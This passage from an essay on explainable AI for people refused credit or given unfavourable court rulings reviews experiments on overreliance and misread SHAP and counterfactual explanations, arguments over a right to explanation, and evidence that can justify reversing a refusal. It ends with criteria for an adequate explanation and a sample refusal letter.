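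Five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a likely reason why explanations helped here and not in Bansal's experiments. The studies tested overreliance, meaning agreement with an AI that is wrong, by having participants solve mazes with an AI's help. As *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises the finding, explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong advice only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. *WebXAII* (2025), which presents software for running such experiments, selects this work for reproduction and describes its protocol as rigorous and representative of the field.

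A heatmap helps a trained inspector check the model's output, because the inspector can look at the highlighted solder joint and see whether it is cracked. "Low income: 55 points" helps a loan officer much less, because nothing in the application shows whether the right figure is 55 or 40. "We recorded your income as £900 a month" explains less about the model but is more useful for checking, because the officer or the applicant can compare it with a payslip in seconds.

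The benefit therefore seems most likely when the explanation points to something its reader can inspect and is competent to judge, and less likely when a layperson has to take the explanation on trust. This reading is plausible but rests on a few experiments. Haag's finding that the type of explanation hardly matters counts somewhat against it, though the types that reviewers compare may not correspond to how easy an explanation is to check.

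Most of these experiments are also very short. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback about which decisions had turned out to be right. Only ten included feedback in any condition, and none varied it to measure its effect. Such experiments can't show whether a loan officer who uses a model for years would gradually learn when to doubt its explanations or stop reading them. The short format is closer to the situation of an applicant, who typically gets one letter and no practice, but most of the experiments study people who receive advice rather than people who have just been refused something.

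### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) put people closer to the applicant's position in *Explanation Navigator*. They trained a small neural network on credit data and presented it as a system that scores requests for a higher credit card limit. In interviews, nine people studied explanations of one applicant's score. All had applied for a credit card before, and none had training in machine learning.

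Participants saw three kinds of explanation in turn: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. For each kind, they had to say which features had mattered most, whether a feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant could do to get a higher score. None of the three explanations was enough on its own to answer all four questions.

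The participants correctly read what each explanation showed. But when a question went beyond the explanation, they rarely said they couldn't tell. They assumed something about how the explanation worked and based their answer on that. One person saw that three features had lowered the score and concluded, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". Anyone who reasoned this way about the refused applicant's card use would advise her to borrow more.

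Other kinds of explanation led to different mistakes. Seven of the nine people assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most to the original score. All nine took the slope or shape of a curve as a measure of importance and thought that a curve drawn for one applicant would apply to others.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". They hide details about how a method works, which does no harm until someone asks a question that depends on those details. SHAP's figures for the refused applicant are leaky because she may well think the 55 points for income are what she would gain if her income were high enough.

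Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct their unfounded conclusions. A dashboard showed participants all three kinds of explanation side by side, which together contained everything they needed. But participants often relied on the kind they liked best and used the others to confirm what they already believed, or ignored them. A chatbot that answered each question with the right kind of explanation didn't reliably help either, since it never told people that their earlier conclusion was unfounded. One participant kept assuming that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones even after reading the SHAP values.

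Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why and then supplies an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people. Some saw only an explanation, some used a limited version of the chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't answer, and the rest used the full version. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot, and "cannot tell from this explanation" was always an option. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised as unanswerable.

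| | SHAP values | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplies the right explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

For SHAP values, people also did better with the full chatbot on questions that the explanation could answer, with 80.4 percent correct compared with 67.6 percent before, so they had not just learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. Some of the gain may come from practice, because people in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants and took about six minutes longer over the study. The evidence that an ordinary chatbot fails is weaker, because it comes only from the nine interviews.

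People who had used the full version of the chatbot did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand than those who had used no chatbot, although they were at least twice as good at recognising what the explanations left open. A lender that relied on a satisfaction survey would therefore have seen little reason to build the chatbot.

A lender can't hold a conversation in a printed letter, but it can answer a likely question in advance. Below the three figures, it could write: "These figures do not show how much your score would rise if one of these things changed. With a sufficient income and no other change, your score would be 650, which is enough for approval." The first sentence warns the applicant against the mistaken inference, and the second gives her the answer she would have been trying to infer.

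### Court rulings and the wish to appeal

So far, a successful explanation has been one that helps people predict a model or use its advice well. A court might have another aim, which is for people to accept its decisions. In November 2026 researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced results from 859 UK adults, who had imagined receiving an unfavourable court ruling made with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked in general, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the others got no explanation. The press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

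| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the process is reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These are sizeable shifts, although people who got an explanation were still inclined to appeal. The researchers think explanations work mainly by making people feel the procedure is fair. Feeling respected was the strongest factor, accounting for 61 to 72 percent of the relationship between explanations and trust. These percentages don't prove that feeling respected caused the trust, since people who trusted the court more for some other reason may also have felt more respected.

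Other experiments also found that explanations can make automated justice seem fairer. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, but that the gap narrows if the AI's decisions are easier to interpret and if people get a hearing. Getting the outcome they want probably matters more to people than either. Pfeuffer reports an online experiment with 929 people that varied how transparent an AI was when it allocated resources. Whether people got what they wanted was the strongest single predictor of whether they found the system fair, trusted it and accepted it.

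Whether fewer appeals are good depends on which rulings people stop appealing. Suppose a court issues 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and people appeal half of the correct rulings and half of the wrong ones. If explanations lower both rates to 40 percent, there are 90 fewer appeals against correct rulings, which saves the court time and spares people the expense of a case they should lose. But ten more people also leave a wrong ruling unchallenged. A defender of the explanations could consider this trade-off worthwhile, but those ten people would have reason to object.

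If an explanation gave people real understanding, fewer people with correct rulings would appeal, because they would see that the ruling was correct. More people with wrong rulings would appeal, because they would be more likely to find the mistake. The overall appeal rate could still fall, since most rulings are correct. But it could also fall if the explanation merely soothed everybody, and a court that looked only at the overall rate could not tell the difference. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because respect is important, and a court can convey respect with a vague or false explanation.

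Atf and Lewis draw on a distinction between "trust enforcement", which means presenting selected facts to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which means giving people all the relevant facts and letting them decide how much to trust it. By the standard of trust empowerment, an explanation succeeds if it leads someone to distrust a bad ruling.

The lender faces the same ambiguity. If a clearer letter halves complaints, applicants may have understood that the refusals followed the scorecard, or they may have stopped looking for errors in their files. The lender could find out which by checking whether people whose income it had recorded wrongly still complained.

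There is little evidence of this kind from courts. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how people evaluate AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how an AI-assisted process affected people whose own cases had gone through it. Experimenters could start with imagined rulings, putting a mistake in half of them, such as a wrong date or someone else's record, and testing whether explanations make people more likely to appeal specifically against the rulings with mistakes.

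## What an affected person needs from an explanation

An explanation that helps people notice a mistaken decision may not help someone who wants a better result next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three reasons people want explanations.

| | Justification | Recourse | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant asks | Should the lender score people this way? | How can I get a loan next time? | Was this refusal a mistake? |
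| What she needs | Evidence that the scorecard is reliable, fair and lawful | Changes that she can make and that would work | Information that gives her a basis for demanding a review |
| Who has to do the work | The lender and outside experts | The lender, which has to recommend changes | The applicant, who has to find the error |

An applicant who wants recourse accepts that the refusal was correct and expects the lender to help her, while one who contests it suspects a mistake, which the lender may prefer that she not find. Huang and Grote also distinguish between having enough evidence to make a lender review a decision and having enough to overturn it. They define contestability by the weaker standard, so an applicant contesting a refusal has to show only a serious possibility of error.

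They expect different statements to be useful for recourse and for contesting a decision. "If you had been white, you would have got the job" is a strong reason to contest a decision, but nobody can act on it to get the next job. They are right about discrimination, but when the problem is a wrong record, one statement can serve both purposes. "With a sufficient income, you would have scored 650 and got the loan" gives the applicant a reason to look for better pay if the lender has her income right, and to complain if it doesn't.

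### The case for a right to explanation

Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, point out that researchers have paid much less attention to why people should have a right to an explanation than to how to produce one. Kate Vredenburgh gives an influential answer in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). The paper uses an account of rights on which a right limits what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

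Vredenburgh calls the interest *informed self-advocacy*. It is an interest in being able to influence the rules, plan one's life around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these things because nobody will tell him what he is accused of or how the court works. The interest matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and whose officials have power and knowledge that those people lack.

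Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to show why people need explanations even when evidence of wrongdoing would let them complain. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test, and every one rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint that the tests were discriminatory. Most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have realised what it meant. They would have needed an explanation of why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job.

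On this account, decision-makers owe people a high-level description of the rules and the main reasons for them. To plan ahead, people also need to know what generally causes the outcome the institution cares about, such as repayment of a loan. Vredenburgh gives the example of an Australian welfare system that calculated debts as if people earned their annual income evenly over the year, and so sent mistaken debt notices to many seasonal workers. Any seasonal worker who learned the rule could see the flaw.

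An explanation of the lender's rule helps an applicant when the rule is at fault. If a clerk entered her income wrongly, the rule may be unobjectionable and studying it would not reveal the mistake, so she also needs to see her own record.

### Objections to the right

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their case to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is so, wanting AI to be more transparent is a mistake.

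The first premise has some support from experiments in which shoppers misreported their reasons for choosing stockings. The second is much weaker. If a bank manager and a neural network both refuse people for reasons nobody can give, the applicant can object to both. Vredenburgh's argument applies to any unavoidable institution, whether or not it uses AI. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. One practical reason to expect more of a model is that a lender can rerun it with changed inputs.

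Another objection is that most people lack the statistical literacy and knowledge of the field to interpret an explanation correctly. Huang and Grote report that Grote and Paulo made this argument in 2025, and that they would rather have independent institutions establish that a model is safe, much as regulators approve medicines. The evidence about SHAP values supports their premise. But comparing a recorded income with a payslip takes no statistics, and testing the model beforehand wouldn't reveal that a particular applicant's record is wrong. For harder questions, Vredenburgh proposes giving people free expert help.

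The remaining objection is that a right to explanation would demand more of institutions than they can reasonably owe. Critics such as Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2024), and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) think it would require more transparency than service industries, public policy or even good science now offer. Taylor would focus instead on models' effects on society. According to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, the research group MINT's summary of Karlan and Kugelberg's article, a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations sometimes have important functions.

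That complaint is reasonable against a *general* right, but it has less force against a duty limited to decisions like refusing credit, for which American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. Huang and Grote reply that the critics' alternatives leave out the individual's agency. A model can be very good for society even if its owner sometimes refuses people by mistake, and the person refused may be the only one with a motive to discover the mistake.

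### What counts as a mistake

To show that a refusal was wrong, the applicant needs some idea of what a correct decision would have been. Freiesleben and colleagues compare three decisions:

in hindsight: approve if she would repay

on the true facts: approve if p(x) > τ

in practice: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x stands for her true features, p(x) for the real chance that someone with those features repays, and τ for the minimum chance of repayment the lender requires. The lender doesn't know x or p(x), so it uses its records of her features, x̃, and its model's estimate of the chance, p̂.

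A lender's decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the one the lender would make in hindsight, knowing whether the applicant would repay. It is *epistemically correct* if it matches the one the lender would make based on the true facts about the applicant. "Normatively" refers to the lender's own aim of lending to people who repay, whether or not that aim is just. Suppose the lender requires a chance of repayment above 90 percent. If it refuses someone with an 80 percent chance who would have repaid, the refusal is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. The lender knowingly accepts some mistakes of this kind when it sets a threshold.

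An applicant who holds a lender to its own standards doesn't have to persuade it to adopt new ones, but this approach doesn't cover complaints about the standards themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that a decision can be epistemically correct and still discriminate if the data reflect past injustice.

### Errors somewhere nearby

People often hope to expose a mistake by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and found an applicant who was refused a loan of 1,344 but would have been approved for 38 more. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. It seems absurd that borrowing more could make anyone a better risk.

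This model refuses one person at 1,344 and approves another at 1,382. Something is clearly wrong with it, but the mistake could be the approval instead of the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if two such similar people deserve the same decision, as common sense suggests, a counterfactual shows only that the model is wrong about at least one of them.

In their example, a single feature runs from 0 to 1 and equals the true chance of repaying. The lender should approve people from 0.5 upward, but its model approves those between 0.25 and 0.75. The model therefore refuses someone at 0.2 and approves someone at 0.26. These two people do deserve the same decision, but both should be refused.

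A LIME explanation proves even less. For someone whose feature value is 0.6, the same model's estimate falls as the feature rises, although the true chance goes up, so LIME gives the feature the wrong sign. Yet the model correctly approves everyone whose value is less than 0.1 away. Because the sign conflicts with common sense, the person can conclude that some of the model's estimates are wrong, but not that any nearby decision is wrong.

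An anchor can conflict with a rule that people consider sufficient for approval, such as having substantial savings. Suppose the model refuses 95 percent of the nearby cases that fit the anchor. If more than 5 percent of all nearby cases fit both the anchor and a correct rule for approval, the model must wrongly refuse some of them, but this again doesn't show whether it is wrong about her.

This last result needs a qualification, because if the applicant herself fits a correct rule that is sufficient for approval, her refusal is wrong. In the counterexample that Freiesleben and colleagues give, the person falls outside the rule. But an applicant who fits the rule wouldn't need an anchor to argue that her refusal is wrong, and few such rules hold without exception. For example, a very high salary may not be sufficient for a loan if the applicant also has large debts.

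The example of the extra 38 is extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues picked the smallest change that would reverse any refusal, and the tree was right only 68 percent of the time, slightly less often than if it had approved everyone (about 70 percent). Their logical point holds for better models too, since most models make mistakes somewhere. Such an explanation may still be useful by Huang and Grote's weaker standard. It wouldn't justify overturning the refusal, but a lender that received it with a complaint ought to have someone look at the case.

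### Evidence for reversing a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues think evidence can justify reversing a decision if it shows that the data were wrong, that the model ignored relevant facts, or that equally accurate models disagree.

The clearest case is a refusal based on wrong data. If the applicant proves that the recorded data about her are wrong, and the model would approve her with the correct data, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model.

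Suppose the refused applicant's notice lists income, credit card balances and length of credit history, and one of these records is wrong. If the lender has overstated her card balance, correcting it brings her score to 640 and she is still refused. If the lender has missed the pay from one of her two part-time jobs, correcting her income brings her score to 650 and she gets the loan. The notice is the same in both cases and doesn't include the figures on file, so she can't tell which record, if any, is wrong.

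Correcting the card balance would still help her, because she would then need only a longer credit history to reach 660.

Even when its records are perfect, a model can leave out a relevant fact because it has no feature for it. The scorecard has no feature for ten years of rent paid on time, but a loan officer could consider it. Freiesleben and colleagues cite the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence, and offer a proof that lenders who follow it make, on average, no more normatively incorrect decisions than lenders who don't.

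The proof counts wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally, so it works in general only for a threshold of 50 percent. Suppose a lender requires a chance of repayment above 90 percent and approves 100 people who each have a 94 percent chance. On average, it is wrong about 6 of them. New evidence then shows that 50 are certain to repay and the other 50 have an 88 percent chance. The lender now refuses those 50, of whom about 44 would have repaid, so it makes 44 mistakes instead of 6. It may still gain, because its threshold implies that a default costs it nine times as much as a lost customer. Extra evidence can hurt applicants as a group. An individual who chooses which evidence to send will usually benefit, but she has to convince the lender that her rent payments change her chance of repaying, since the lender probably has no estimate of their effect.

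Equally accurate models that disagree about someone are more difficult to interpret. If 60 of 100 such models would refuse her and 40 would approve her, at least 40 are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct. In general, if a lender picks one of these models at random,

chance that it is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares

This bound applies before anyone knows what the chosen model decides, so it doesn't mean that her refusal has a 40 percent chance of being wrong. If she should be refused, all 60 models that refuse her are correct.

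Disagreement between a lender's models is a good reason for a person to review an applicant's case, but a weaker reason to approve her. A lender that approved everyone its models disagreed about would have adopted a more lenient rule. Freiesleben and colleagues also require a random sample of models from the lender's own selection process, chosen without regard to her features, so she couldn't rely on one rival rule that happens to give her 650 points.

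They say the GDPR arguably entitles people to all three kinds of evidence, but accept that providing it could be expensive and reveal trade secrets.

### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote examine which failures a counterfactual can detect. Counterfactuals work best for detecting discrimination, but only if the person gets the right one. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. To find this, someone has to check what happens when race and gender change together. With five protected characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations of changes to check. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to send can easily choose one that reveals no discrimination, such as "If you had had a PhD, you would have got the job."

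A counterfactual can also show that a generally reliable pattern doesn't fit a particular person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he would not be if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is sensible. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. This gives him good grounds to contest the prediction, but he needs to know enough medicine to recognise them.

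Counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in a person's records. A woman whose bank has miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio will discover the error only if the counterfactual she receives happens to mention that ratio. Huang and Grote think the bank should ask her to confirm the data instead.

One proposal is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions. This gives a lender less opportunity to select convenient explanations, and people can draw on facts about themselves that the lender doesn't know. The number is limited because enough answers would let someone copy the model or infer private information from it.

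The refused applicant could find both of her routes to approval with four questions, and those routes are all she needs for recourse. But she would still not know that the lender had missed one of her jobs. To find that error, she has to see the income the lender recorded. She then has to query the model with the correct income to see the result.

Someone facing a model with hundreds of features would have trouble deciding what to ask. Huang and Grote therefore recommend case workers who know the law, the field and the model. They compare the case worker to a doctor who asks a patient with unexplained headaches about things the patient wouldn't have thought to mention. They don't claim this would be cheap, and they leave open how much cost is tolerable.

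### Reasons for the rule

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that lenders should give consumers justifications instead of raw technical explanations, which amount to a "regulatory fiction" of transparency. A judge justifies a decision by setting out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that leads from them to the result, not by reporting brain activity, and Górski wants the same from lenders. European guidance on automated decisions points in this direction by recommending that organisations tell people which categories of data they use and why they consider them pertinent.

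Górski uses "justification" to mean justifying the individual refusal, whereas Huang and Grote use it to mean justifying the model as a whole. The applicant could want either. The comparison with judges also suggests a danger. Górski describes justification as external and persuasive, and a lender could write a persuasive argument unrelated to how it reached the decision. It could cite "unstable employment", which might be a respectable reason to refuse a loan, even if that played no part in the decision. Górski reads the EU right to explanation as covering technical explanation as well as justification, which is the safer position. The lender should have to explain how it reached the decision before arguing that the decision was right.

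In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed experts on data protection law several computed explanations of a refused loan. Nine experts answered a questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six interviews. The experts generally found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand. They considered SHAP values for the model as a whole inadequate for contesting the refusal or checking whether it was lawful and fair. A small majority accepted counterfactuals as a basis for contesting the refusal, but the group did not accept them for checking its lawfulness. One expert thought the counterfactuals "great to make a customer happy" but no help in assessing discrimination.

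Nine people are far too few to rank the methods, and they were judging on behalf of laypeople. Still, the fact that specialists struggled suggests that laypeople may too. State and colleagues recommend adding plain text to any chart, combining general and individual information, and giving the reasons behind the decision.

The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, took a similarly broad view in guidance it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. It put the guidance under review in 2025, after Parliament changed data protection law. The guidance divides explanations into six kinds: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. SHAP and LIME mainly help explain the rationale. The applicant would need the explanation of the data to find an error in her recorded income, and to get it corrected, she would need to know who is responsible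 for the decision.

### Criteria for an adequate explanation

The evidence supports the following criteria for what a lender should give someone it refuses. They are not equally secure.

| An adequate explanation | Why she needs it | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Is true of the decision, including anything besides the model that affected it | A false reason can cost her the loan or a valid complaint | How to measure faithfulness for opaque models |
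| Gives the recorded facts and their sources | She can't find a wrong record without them | Very little |
| States the rule in plain words, with its cut-offs | She can check how it applies to her and predict new cases | Whether cut-offs are trade secrets |
| Gives different routes to approval, each tested on the model | She may be unable to take the shortest one | How to choose routes when there are many |
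| Gives reasons for the rule | She can judge whether a factor is objectionable | Whether lenders owe this to individuals |
| Offers a review by someone who can correct records, consider new evidence and test changes | She needs a way to act on what she finds | The cost, and how many questions to allow |
| Lets its recipients answer questions about new cases | A clear letter can still mislead them | Whether the lender should have to test this |
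| Reports whether equally accurate models disagree about her | The decision may have depended on an arbitrary choice of model | Whether this justifies reversal or only review |

The lender's present notice reads "income; credit card balances; length of credit history". To rewrite it, suppose that the lender counts an income below £1,500 a month as low, card debt above half the limit as high, and a history under three years as short. The new notice could read:

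> We refused your application because our automated scorecard gave you 580 points and we require 650. No other rule affected the decision, and no member of staff took part in it. We refuse people who have a low income together with high card use, a short credit history, or both. We recorded your income as £900 a month from the bank statements you sent us, and we count less than £1,500 as low. The credit bureau told us that you owe £2,600 of a £5,000 card limit, and we count more than half the limit as high. It also told us that your credit history is 14 months long, and we count less than three years as short. If any of these figures are wrong, you can ask us to correct them. If your income was at least £1,500, that correction alone would bring your score to 650 and we would approve the loan. Correcting only your card balance or only your credit history would not change the decision, but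 correcting both could. If the figures are right, you could qualify in future with an income of at least £1,500. On your current income, you would need both to owe no more than £2,500 on your cards and to wait 22 months for your history to reach three years. We may change our rules, so it is best to check with us before relying on this. We use this rule because we tested it on 1,000 past borrowers. It would have refused 100 of them, of whom 50 repaid and 50 did not. If you have evidence that you would repay, such as a record of rent payments, you can send it to us, and a member of staff who can overrule the score will consider it. You can also ask us how other changes would affect your score, and a free independent adviser can help you.

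An applicant with two part-time jobs would probably see at once that £900 is her pay from only one of them. An applicant on a fixed pension would learn that her card debt is only £100 too high, which she could not have known from the words "credit card balances". Anyone who thinks the rule is too harsh can point out that half of the people it would have refused repaid their loans.

The notice leaves out how much the models disagree, because applicants could easily misread a bare percentage as the chance that the refusal was wrong. The lender could use that percentage internally to decide which refusals a person should review first. The lender would also have to test the notice on applicants before relying on it, for instance by asking them whether paying £100 off their cards would be enough to get the loan.
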